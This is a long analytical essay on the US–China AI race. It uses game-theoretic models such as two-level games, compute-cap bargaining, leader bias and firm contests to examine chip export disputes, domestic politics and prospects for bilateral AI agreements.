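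A government acts most like one player when its leader is paying attention, has clear goals, and doesn't depend on people with outside support or private information. The US government has met these conditions only some of the time when making policy on AI chips.

### Selling chips to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

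Officials who want the United States to lead in AI can reasonably disagree about selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in 2025 that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Officials who opposed the sales thought the chips would strengthen China's armed forces and AI companies. If the two sides disagree only about whether sales protect an American lead, evidence on how fast Chinese chipmakers are improving might settle the argument. That evidence would do much less to persuade an official whose aim was to help an American company or to collect the government's 25% cut of the sales.

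The dispute became public in November 2026. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) report in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that the Commerce Department had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. The department also has an internal conflict because it both promotes American business and enforces export controls. Allison quotes the saying "Where you stand depends on where you sit" to describe this kind of conflict.

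Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 12 November that he was leaving over a personal scandal that also raised fears of Chinese espionage, although the facts remain unclear. On the same day, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described lawmakers' demands for investigations of Nvidia and oversight of the Commerce Department. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the department then issued a "long-awaited" rule. The rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where Chinese customers could rent computing power remotely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November.

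In a model with one American player, policy changes only when that player's payoffs, beliefs or options change. The scandal changed how much trouble the Commerce Department would face for waiting, but it's hard to see how it changed the strategic value of chips. It probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since people had been expecting the rule for some time.

Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said instead that Washington had long wanted tighter controls and was using Huang's troubles as a pretext. Their account treats the United States as a single player with a steady aim. Global Times is a state newspaper and has reasons to describe America that way. But if Chinese officials also believe it, they will see the rule as hostile even though it resulted largely from an argument among Americans.

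That argument was still going on when the rule took effect. According to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee planned to question Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent together in December, after reports that they disagreed about chip exports. Trump could end such a disagreement by overruling or dismissing one of them, and the H200 decision shows that he can settle the policy himself when he wants to. A modeller could reasonably use his payoffs for that decision, but the licences that officials approve or delay between such decisions are harder to explain this way.

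### Congress, the states and the agencies

Trump can't dismiss members of Congress or state governors. In 2025 his allies tried to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. The House of Representatives approved this moratorium in May as part of a budget bill that passed by one vote. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California and New York passed safety laws for the largest developers despite this opposition.

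Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws treated the country as one player. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the head of a technology trade group who called the moratorium "important in the race against China" and a lobbyist who warned that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down. But the companies get the profits from fewer rules, while residents of the states bear part of the risk. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race gives AI companies a convenient excuse for neglecting safety. People at home can therefore have a reason to exaggerate the rivalry with China, even if it is real.

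AI companies spend money to influence policy in Washington, but they do not act as one player either. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and favours a single national framework with light rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safety rules.

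Agencies can also slow companies down without anyone deciding that the country should slow down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and might force it to change how its models are designed. The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation looks more like Allison's organisational process than a move in a race with China, although politics may also have influenced which companies the FTC targeted.

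In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, data centres' effect on electricity bills, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that strong AI laws had become much more likely. But Trump can still veto such laws.

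### How the game depends on who decides

The American system can be put into the RAND model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence. With the numbers used earlier, racing is dominant if a country puts the cost of catastrophe, *c*, below 1.6. Suppose the president puts it at 1 and most of Congress puts it at 2. These are their payoffs:

| | President (*c* = 1) | Congress (*c* = 2) |
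|---|---|---|
| Both countries pace | 6 | 6 |
| The US races and China paces | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| The US paces and China races | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both countries race | 5 | 4 |

If the president decides, racing is better whatever China does, and if China sees things the same way, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If Congress decides, pacing is the best reply when China paces, as in a coordination game. The game therefore depends on who decides, even when the country, its technology and its rival stay the same.

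The US Constitution divides power over legislation between the president and Congress. A law to slow AI development needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. If companies are already racing and 60% of each house want a slower pace, the president can veto the law and the race continues. But if a law already limits the pace, the president would need Congress to repeal it, and Congress would refuse. Two countries with identical presidents and legislatures could have opposite policies because they started with different laws.

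A rival has to guess who will control American policy. Suppose the Chinese government also puts *c* at 2, and believes the United States will pace with probability *p*. Pacing then gives China 6*p* + 2.4(1 − *p*), and racing gives it 5.6*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Pacing is better only if *p* is above 80%. If Chinese officials think Congress has a 70% chance of getting its way, they will race, even if they are certain that Congress wants to pace. If Congress expects this, it will prefer to race as well. Doubt about who controls American policy can thus cause a race that both Congress and the Chinese government wanted to avoid.

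### China's ministries, provinces and companies

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found a different kind of division in their 1988 book on Chinese energy policy. Authority below the top leaders was split among ministries and provinces, many of equal rank. Bodies of equal rank can't give each other binding orders, so large projects required long bargaining. The planned Three Gorges Dam, for example, was meant to protect areas downstream from floods but would submerge land upstream. Disputes that officials couldn't settle went up to a few leaders who had little time. Political scientists call this system fragmented authoritarianism.

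Asia Society's 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, calls Chinese AI governance "fragmented by design". The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content and algorithms, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and data centres. The police, the intelligence service and the armed forces have their own interests. Xi Jinping has also divided the work among several senior leaders instead of giving AI to one of them. This may make it harder for any of them to become too powerful, but it also makes policy harder to coordinate.

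Provincial officials add to the problem because they have reasons to chase the same fashionable industries. In July 2025 Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Many local governments had already backed data centres, some of which reportedly sat mostly idle. Adding up all the chips in China therefore overstates how much compute a single Chinese project could easily use.

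Chinese companies have different aims too. Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips so that the country depends less on the United States, but many prefer Nvidia's, which perform better and work with the software their engineers already use. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Some local governments then offered cheaper electricity to data centres with Chinese chips, which use more power for the same work.

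The United States and China are each divided internally over chip sales. American security officials and Chinese industrial planners both want Chinese companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, though for opposite reasons. Nvidia and many Chinese AI companies want more sales. Chinese experts told Global Times that American pressure could speed up the switch to domestic chips. That would suit the planners in Beijing and hurt companies that need computing power now. A model with one payoff for "China" would have to count the faster switch as either a gain or a loss.

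### Is China closer to a single player?

There is good evidence for the common view that China can act as one because the Communist Party controls the state, the courts and, when it chooses, the companies. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a giant financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin. AI companies must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer chatbots to the Chinese public. No American agency has a comparable general power over releases. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but they can decline.

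China has conflicting goals, but this alone doesn't make it several players. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor describes a Hangzhou company that said AI could do much of a worker's job, offered him lower pay, and dismissed him when he refused. A court ruled the dismissal illegal. The contributor sees a tension between innovation, Xi's top economic priority, and political stability, his top security priority. A single player can have both goals and decide how much of one to give up for the other.

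Bendor and Hammond's two sources of influence, independent allies and information, give a better test. Chinese officials have few independent allies who could protect them if they defied Xi, which makes China much closer to a single player than the United States. But it is no closer when it comes to information. Xi can't personally test an AI model or visit every data centre, so he depends on reports from agencies that want bigger budgets, provinces that want investment and companies that want to keep their data. The National Data Administration, created in 2023 to get companies to share data, has reportedly met resistance even when it tried to find out what data they had.

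The common claim that China acts as one player is therefore about right when Xi makes a decision himself and can easily check the result, as with stopping one company's product. It is much less reliable for a secret or nationwide slowdown in training, which many officials and companies would have reasons to evade. A foreign government that relied on the claim might trust Xi's promise of a slowdown without considering whether those officials and companies would carry it out.

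### The AI dialogue agreed in May 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to start talks on AI. Bessent said they would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". According to ChinaFile, the Trump administration had opposed restrictions on AI developers when it took office in 2025, but some of its members changed their minds after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the company considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly.

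Asia Society argues that bureaucratic fragmentation will limit the talks even if both leaders want them to succeed. It calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to test AI models can't make decisions about them, and those with authority often can't test the models. The work is spread out in both countries:

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
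| Assessing security threats | National Security Agency, cyber agencies | Police, intelligence service, armed forces |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission, industry ministry |
| International talks | Treasury, State Department | Foreign ministry |

CAISI has the most experience of testing frontier models, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and it can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Bessent has a leading role in the dialogue because he runs the trade negotiations it grew out of, not because the Treasury knows much about AI. China's foreign ministry can negotiate but can't give orders to the security services or the planners. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI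 is a network of institutes. Some of the institutes do testing, but the network itself does not.

The two governments held earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024, led mostly by diplomats and White House staff rather than technical experts, but the channel didn't survive the change of American president. Asia Society blames the lack of expert institutions behind it. That is plausible, but a new president might have dropped a better-staffed dialogue too. ChinaFile also mentions doubts unrelated to organisation, such as the difficulty of verifying an agreement and the suspicion that Beijing would use the talks to complain about export controls. Asia Society itself accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental.

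Overlapping agencies also have an advantage, because one may notice a danger that another misses. If CAISI and the National Security Agency each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a dangerous ability in a model, the chance that at least one noticed it would be 75%. The United States would lose some of that protection if it merged them into a single evaluator to make talks with China easier. It lacks someone with a clear duty to act on a warning from either agency.

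Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce several limited arrangements rather than one treaty, perhaps starting with cybersecurity and biological weapons. The two countries' only concrete understanding on AI dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders could make that promise on behalf of their countries unusually easily because they already controlled the weapons. A promise to slow AI development would also depend on companies and, in the United States, probably on Congress.

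## What changes when leaders bargain at home and abroad at once?

A leader who wants a deal with a foreign government usually has to strike another one at home. The political scientist Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game and pictured the leader at two tables. The leader's foreign counterpart sits at one, and domestic legislators, agencies, interest groups and party figures sit at the other. A move that makes sense at one table can be a mistake at the other, and a leader who disappoints the people at the home table may lose office.

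Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to stop holding down its oil prices. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to get it alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant and let the other countries push him into a stimulus he privately favoured. Putnam concluded that "the state" should be a plural noun. If each country were modelled as one player, each promise would look like a sacrifice made in return for the others.

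American officials who want to slow AI development would be taking a risk if they relied on similar help from Chinese pressure. Putnam thought foreign pressure was more likely to cause a backlash when the public saw its source as an adversary.

### Negotiating a cap on training compute

A country's win-set contains all the international agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal is possible only if it lies in both countries' win-sets. Approval can be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds Senate vote that a US treaty requires. It can also be informal, and it isn't limited to democracies. If Chinese provinces and companies could quietly ignore a limit on AI training, Beijing would in effect need their approval too.

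Suppose the United States and China want to cap the compute they use for training AI models at a combined 100 units a year and are negotiating how to divide it. China's leaders can get approval at home for any deal that gives China at least 30 units, so the United States can get at most 70. In the Senate, 51 senators would accept a deal that gave the United States 50 units, 67 would accept 60, and 80 would accept 75. The negotiators settle halfway between the smallest US share the Senate would approve and the largest US share China would accept.

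| Senate votes required | Least the US can accept | Possible US shares | US share in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 50 to 70 | 60 |
| 67 | 60 | 60 to 70 | 65 |
| 80 | 75 | None | No deal |

The two-thirds rule gets the United States 5 more units than a simple majority would, because its negotiators can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything below 60. But if the rule required 80 votes, there would be no deal, even though 67 senators and the people who matter in China would prefer a 65–35 split over an uncontrolled race. Schelling noted in 1960 that negotiators' inability to make concessions can give them power but also risks a stalemate.

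The senators and their opinions are the same in every row. A modeller who treats the United States as one player has to give it a single minimum, but the right minimum could be 50, 60 or 75, depending on the voting rule.

Win-sets also depend on how bad it would be to have no agreement, because legislators compare a deal with that outcome. Suppose a serious AI accident frightens the Senate, and 67 senators would now accept 40 units. The possible US shares then run from 40 to 70. A deal is easier to reach, but the halfway point falls from 65 to 55, so the United States gets 10 units less.

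A leader can enlarge the win-set by offering legislators something in return for their votes. Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaty approved. Foreign governments can also win votes with concessions, and Putnam argues that the value of a concession depends on whose votes it changes. If the undecided senators came from farming states, a Chinese promise to buy $2 billion of soybeans might do more to win approval for a compute cap than a $10 billion concession spread across the whole economy. A unitary actor would prefer the $10 billion. Putnam suggested checking how often governments target their concessions in this way to test whether his theory or the unitary actor model explains negotiations better.

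Divisions at home can even make a deal easier. Suppose a treaty could limit either the size of training runs or the military use of AI. Suppose also that 45% of legislators would accept only the limit on training, another 45% would accept only the military limit, and the other 10% would accept either. Either treaty would pass with 55% of the vote, so the negotiators have two chances of finding one that suits the other country. If the 90% would all accept only the limit on training, only that treaty could pass.

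Overlapping win-sets don't guarantee a deal, because the leader can still refuse it. In 1919 about 80% of the Senate would probably have approved the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept. President Woodrow Wilson rejected the reservations, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

### Promises that a leader can't keep

In a prisoner's dilemma, players break agreements because they gain by doing so. Putnam calls this voluntary defection. Involuntary defection happens when a leader means to keep a promise but can't get it approved at home. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a way of valuing imports that favoured domestic producers, but Congress refused to approve the change.

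Whether a government breaks a pause in AI development by choice or because its legislature won't comply matters for enforcement. A threat to race forever can deter a government tempted to cheat, but it is much less useful against a president who is already trying to persuade Congress to comply, unless it frightens Congress as well. A rival may also be unable to tell which kind of defection it faces, since a leader who cheats on purpose can blame the legislature. Inspectors who found an illegal training run might be able to measure it precisely without learning whether the government had ordered it, tolerated it or failed to stop it.

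*When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida, 1993) presents a formal model in which ratification can fail when the negotiators don't both know the domestic actors' preferences. If both know them, ratification is not a problem, because they would never sign a deal that either country would reject.

In the compute cap example, suppose China makes one final offer, and both governments think the smallest US share the Senate would approve is equally likely to be 55, 60 or 65 units. China's own minimum is still 30.

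| US share that China offers | China's gain over its minimum | Chance of approval | China's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | 1/3 | 5 |
| 60 | 10 | 2/3 | 6.7 |
| 65 | 5 | Certain | 5 |

China does best on average by offering the US 60. The president signs in good faith, and the Senate rejects the treaty one time in three, even though a US share of 65 would have satisfied everybody. This couldn't happen with a single American player, who would know its own minimum and turn down any offer below it instead of signing.

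Better information would help, but negotiators have reasons to distort it. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent a leading senator, Robert Byrd, to convince Schmidt that freeing oil prices immediately was politically impossible but that doing it by 1981 was feasible. Carter was telling the truth, but a president who knew that the Senate would accept 55 units would be tempted to say 65. Putnam found that the negotiators in Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics, even though their countries were allies with free newspapers. American officials probably know far less about which Chinese agencies would resist a cap.

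### Does a small win-set improve a leader's terms?

The Schelling conjecture is the idea that constraints at home help a negotiator abroad. Helen Milner, who named it, and Peter Rosendorff modelled trade talks in 1997. In their model, a hawkish legislature improved its negotiator's terms only if it wasn't too hawkish, and greater division at home made cooperation harder. Butler (2004) objected in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table* that their bargaining formula left out compromises that real negotiators should be expected to make.

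Most early models also constrained only one side. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, gave both negotiators a legislature to satisfy. If one faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained. When both constraints are high, their effects can cancel out. In the compute example, the two-thirds rule raised the US share from 60 to 65. If China's minimum also rose, from 30 to 40, the only possible deal would give the United States 60 again. Iida (1996) likewise found that constraints on both sides lead to fairly equal agreements.

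Tarar's results change when the negotiators are unsure about each other's constraints. The more constrained side may then do worse, and delay can leave both worse off than if neither were constrained. Delay would be especially harmful in talks about AI, because companies could keep training larger models during them.

The effect of a domestic constraint also depends on whose interests the legislature protects. In Tarar (2005), *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, a president elected by the whole nation gains from being constrained, but the head of a coalition government may lose. Suppose a coalition partner demands 20 more units of compute for companies in its own region. If the foreign government gives up only 10, the other 10 must come from companies in the prime minister's region. The prime minister's supporters are then worse off, even though the country as a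 whole gets a better deal.

All this assumes that legislators vote for any deal they prefer to having none. Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification* lets them reject such a deal in the hope of a better one. This can give the president leverage even when senators have a large win-set because they fear a race so much that they would prefer almost any cap to no cap. If the senators are patient and share some of the president's interests, China has to offer them enough to make waiting unattractive, so the president gets better terms.

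Humphreys finds an exception when the negotiators are very impatient and the benefits are hard to divide. In one of his examples, the ratifier wants something that neither negotiator wants. The concession that wins its approval with the least loss to the negotiators lowers their payoffs from 9 and 10 to about 8.3 and 9.7. Leaders who are desperate to stop a dangerous race might be in this position.

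A leader who believed in the Schelling conjecture might even create a constraint by giving somebody else a veto. *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining* shows that this can backfire. If the foreign government is unsure what the negotiator wants, the negotiator won't give a veto to somebody whose aims are extreme and very different from their own.

Pahre (2001) disputes the common view that divided government makes international cooperation harder. Division makes a treaty harder to ratify, but it can also leave the government worse off without one. For example, if talks failed, a united American government might pass AI safety laws of its own, while a divided one might be unable to pass any. The divided government would then have more to gain from a treaty. But its legislators might block the treaty for the same reasons they blocked the laws.

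In all of these models, a small win-set can prevent a deal. The models differ on whether a small win-set improves the deals that are still reached, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the negotiators know and what the legislators want. A president who exaggerates the Senate's hostility to get a few more units of compute therefore risks the whole agreement for an uncertain gain.

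### Leaders who gain more than their countries

Leaders have their own goals as well as legislatures to satisfy. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A ruler who would collect 3% of the gains and bear 2% of the losses has a bias of 1.5. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the country would.

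Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each of them 5, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country's expected gain is 20 (half of 40), and its expected loss is 25 (half of 40, plus the 5 for fighting). An unbiased leader stays at peace, but a leader with a bias of 1.5 counts the gain as 30 and attacks.

The other country can prevent this war if its leader is unbiased. It would lose 5 on average in a war, so it would rather pay the aggressor 4. The biased leader values that payment at 6, more than the 5 expected from fighting. But if both leaders have a bias of 1.5, both want the war and no payment can stop it. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased countries can always avoid war through payments, provided they can enforce the peace afterwards.

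Bias can also start an AI race, although Jackson and Morelli didn't model one. In the RAND example, racing is dominant for a country if its loss from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6. Suppose the loss is 2, so the country does better to pace if its rival paces. A leader with a bias of 1.5 gives the gains one and a half times as much weight, which raises the threshold to 2.4, so the leader races. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured a real leader's bias.

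| | Country's payoff | Leader's payoff with a bias of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pace | 6 | 9 |
| It races and the rival paces | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| It paces and the rival races | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Both countries race | 4 | 7 |

One biased leader is enough to start the race, just as one optimistic government is, and each country then gets 4 instead of the 6 it could have had.

Bias is easier to overcome here than in the war example. Even the biased leader prefers mutual pacing, worth 9, to mutual racing, worth 7, and would sign an agreement that inspectors could enforce. That would change if the leader gained from the race itself, for instance through emergency powers that a pause would end. If the leader valued those powers at more than 2, he or she would prefer mutual racing, and better inspections wouldn't help.

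Leaders can also be more cautious than their countries. A president who would lose office after an AI disaster, and get little credit for winning the race, might have a bias of 0.5. The threshold would then fall to 0.8. If the country's loss from a catastrophe were 1, the country would gain by racing against a rival that paced, but this president would pace too.

A country may even want a biased leader, because other countries will pay to keep such a leader peaceful. Jackson and Morelli find that when payments are possible, at least one of the two countries will choose a biased leader. Fershtman and Judd describe a similar strategy, in which owners reward managers for sales to make rivals retreat. If the countries are uncertain about each other's strength when they choose their leaders, the strategy can lead to war. Similarly, voters might elect a president who is hawkish on AI to get a larger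 share of a compute cap, but end up in an AI race instead.

Elections can also discourage a hawk already in office from making a deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) finds that if voters choose the candidate they expect to perform best, hawks may reject agreements that would benefit both countries. A hawk's appeal may depend on an unresolved dispute that needs a tough negotiator, so a hawkish president who settled the AI race before an election could remove a reason to vote for a hawk.

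### Successors who abandon the deal

A deal that both leaders want can still fail if they expect somebody else to end it. Suppose two countries play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, a country gets 5 if it races alone, 3 if both pace, 1 if both race and 0 if it paces alone. Both pace until one races, and then both race forever. A country that cheats gains 2 in that period (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3).

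The discount factor, δ, is today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next period. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating brings no net gain if this is at least 2, so cooperation can last if δ is at least 0.5.

Now suppose that in each period there is a probability *q* that a new leader abandons the deal, after which both countries race. Cheating is less costly than before, because the future cooperation that it destroys might never have happened. The condition becomes

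δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5.

If δ is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, the left side is 0.45 and cooperation fails. The leaders who made the deal break it immediately, because neither has enough reason to keep a promise that will probably soon be worthless. With δ at 0.9, cooperation can hold only if *q* is no higher than about 0.44.

That limit applies to both countries together. If each has an independent 30% chance of getting a leader who abandons the deal, the deal has only a 49% chance of surviving a period. The left side is then about 0.44, and cooperation fails, although it would have survived either country's turnover alone.

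The same formula applies to a leader who cares only about payoffs received in office and leaves with probability *q* each period. If *q* is 0.5, such a leader has too little reason to cooperate, even if the successor would have kept the deal. A government therefore may not care about the distant future even when its voters do.

How serious this is depends on the length of a period, the time a cheat has before the rival responds. A *q* of 0.5 is plausible if a period is a four-year presidential term, but that assumes the rival takes four years to notice a secret training run and react. A 50% chance of abandonment over four years is only about 1.4% a month if the risk is spread evenly. If inspectors can catch a cheat within a month and the monthly discount factor is 0.99, the left side is about 0.98 and turnover hardly matters. Quick detection can therefore make up for unstable government,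 unless one month of secret racing would give a country a decisive lead.

The Paris climate agreement shows how quickly a country's policy can change with its president. Barack Obama joined it without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty. Donald Trump took the United States out, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump began withdrawing again on the day he returned to office in 2025. Joining without Senate approval avoided the problem of a small win-set, but it also made the agreement easy for Obama's successor to leave.

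Senate approval would not have been a complete safeguard. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew the United States from a treaty limiting missile defences that the Senate had approved by a huge majority thirty years earlier. A law that capped the compute American companies could use would bind the next president more firmly, because only Congress could repeal it. If such a law reduced *q* from 0.5 to 0.2, the left side of the condition would rise from 0.45 to 0.72, and cooperation could last.

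A legislature that makes a deal hard to approve can also make it hard to abandon. China's leader, by contrast, can stay in office indefinitely and needs few people's consent to sign an agreement, but no independent legislature or court could hold him to it if he changed his mind.

### Making promises costly to break

A leader can also make a promise credible by making it in public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, such as lost votes or prestige, which grow as the public confrontation continues. A leader who doesn't want to fight would therefore avoid escalating for long, so each side can learn from the other's behaviour whether the other prefers war to a settlement.

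Fearon wrote about threats, but the idea extends to promises. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a leader who breaks a public promise to pace loses support at home worth 3. Racing against a rival that paces is then worth 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from mutual pacing. If the leader loses nothing by racing after the rival has broken its own promise, racing remains the best reply to racing. When both leaders would lose support in this way, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. This requires leaders and audiences to be different people, because a country that was a single player would have nobody at home to punish it for breaking its word.

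Researchers disagree about whether audience costs matter much in practice. In survey experiments in 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. But critics who examined crises since 1945 found hardly any in which audience costs worked as the theory predicts. They argue that leaders avoid threats that would limit their options, that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency, and that authoritarian opponents don't notice the signal. In the few cases where audience costs played a minor part, the public was hawkish before the leader made any threat.

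The survey results and the historical record are compatible, because people may dislike inconsistency when surveyed while leaders rarely put themselves in a position where that dislike would be decisive. The case studies are more relevant to whether governments can rely on audience costs, because they examine what leaders did when the stakes were real.

Scholars also disagree about whether democracies are better at generating audience costs. Fearon suggested that they should be, but later statistical work on military disputes found that most autocracies do it just as well. An autocrat's audience is the elite, whose members can impose these costs if they are able to organise against the leader and foreigners can see that they might. By this reasoning, a public promise by China's leader would be credible only if senior officials could punish him for breaking it, and foreign governments have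 little evidence that they could.

All this evidence concerns threats to fight. If voters mainly judge the policy, an American president who broke a promise to pace AI development would lose little support from people who had wanted to race. The promise would be credible only if enough voters wanted restraint or cared about the country keeping its word.

Audiences may also punish restraint. In a model by Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2011), leaders of full and limited democracies risk losing power if they don't stand up to foreign threats. The leader of a full democracy also loses the median voter's support by attacking a country that isn't hostile, while the leader of a limited democracy has less to fear from being too aggressive. If American voters regard China's AI programme as hostile, a president who has publicly promised to win the AI race could lose more support by accepting a compute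 cap than by breaking one.

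## What changes when many firms race and governments set the rules?

Presidents and party leaders can promise to slow AI development, but companies do most of the developing, and each side of the race has several. Dividing a side into companies can speed up the race or slow it down, depending largely on who receives the prize.

### Three ways to compete for the same prize

The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, is a simple game in which players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. Each player's chance equals its share of the total effort, and no player recovers what it spent.

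Suppose two unitary states compete for a prize worth 120. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A's average payoff is 120*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. Each extra unit of spending raises A's average winnings by 120*b*/(*a* + *b*)², so A keeps spending until this falls to 1, the cost of the unit. B does the same, and when they spend equal amounts the expression becomes 30/*a*. This equals 1 when each state spends 30, for a total of 60.

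Suppose there are six independent firms, three in each country, and each wants the whole prize for itself. If one firm spends *x* and all six together spend *X*, an extra unit of spending brings the firm 120(*X* − *x*)/*X*². When all six spend equally, the other five account for five sixths of the total, so this is 100/*X*. Each firm spends until an extra unit brings in exactly one unit, so the total is 100.

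Finally, suppose the three firms on the winning side share the prize equally. A firm on side A gets only 40 if its side wins, so an extra unit of spending brings it 40*b*/(*a* + *b*)². When the two sides spend the same amount, this is 10/*a*. Each side therefore spends 10, for a total of 20. The firms free-ride because each bears the full cost of its own spending but gets only a third of what its side gains.

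| Players | Total spending | Prize minus spending |
|---|---|---|
| Two unitary states | 60 | 60 |
| Six firms that each want the whole prize | 100 | 20 |
| Two sides of three firms that share the prize | 20 | 100 |

The two-state version fits a race between government weapons programmes, each with one budget. The version with six independent firms fits the commercial race better, since OpenAI loses a customer whether that customer goes to Anthropic or to a Chinese company. The shared prize fits benefits that go to a whole country, such as a military lead. An American company that spends money to keep the United States ahead of China also helps its American competitors, which pay nothing. Anthropic's commitment to spend roughly $900 billion is therefore hard to explain by a wish to beat China and makes more sense as the pursuit of a private prize.

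Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, studied how such free-riding reduces the total that groups spend, and how the result depends on the rule for dividing the prize. He considered rules that divide part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to each member's spending. If the whole prize is divided in proportion to spending, a firm's average share of the prize is its side's chance of winning, *a*/*X*, times its share within the side, *x*/*a*. The *a* cancels, leaving *x*/*X*, so the firm behaves as it would if it belonged to no side, and total spending is again 100. If only a fraction *w* of the prize is divided in proportion to spending, the total is 20 + 80*w*.

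When *w* is one half, the six firms spend 60 in total, the same as two unitary states would. An analyst who saw only the totals would conclude that each country was acting as one player. The difference would show up if a government changed the rule for awarding AI contracts. Giving them to the companies with the most compute would push spending up, and spreading them evenly would push it down.

Karl Wärneryd (1998) and Kai Konrad (2004) studied the case where companies may also fight over the prize after their side has won it. If three firms compete for a prize of 120, they spend 80 in total and are left with an average of 13.3 each. Because a firm gains only that much from its side's victory, the two sides together spend only 6.7 against each other beforehand. Total spending is about 87, and 92% of it goes toward beating firms from the same country.

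Johannes Münster (2007) modelled groups that fight each other while their members also fight among themselves. He found a "group cohesion effect", in which members put less effort into fighting each other when the contest between groups becomes more decisive. If this applied to AI, a sharper rivalry with China would make American companies compete less at home. But the result is hard to apply, because a company uses the same chips and researchers against domestic and foreign rivals.

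Less spending isn't always good for a side, either. Suppose country A is unitary and country B has three firms that share the prize. A then spends 22.5 and B's firms spend 7.5, so A wins 75% of the time. These are the countries' average payoffs after spending:

| | B unitary | B divided |
|---|---|---|
| A unitary | 30, 30 | 67.5, 22.5 |
| A divided | 22.5, 67.5 | 50, 50 |

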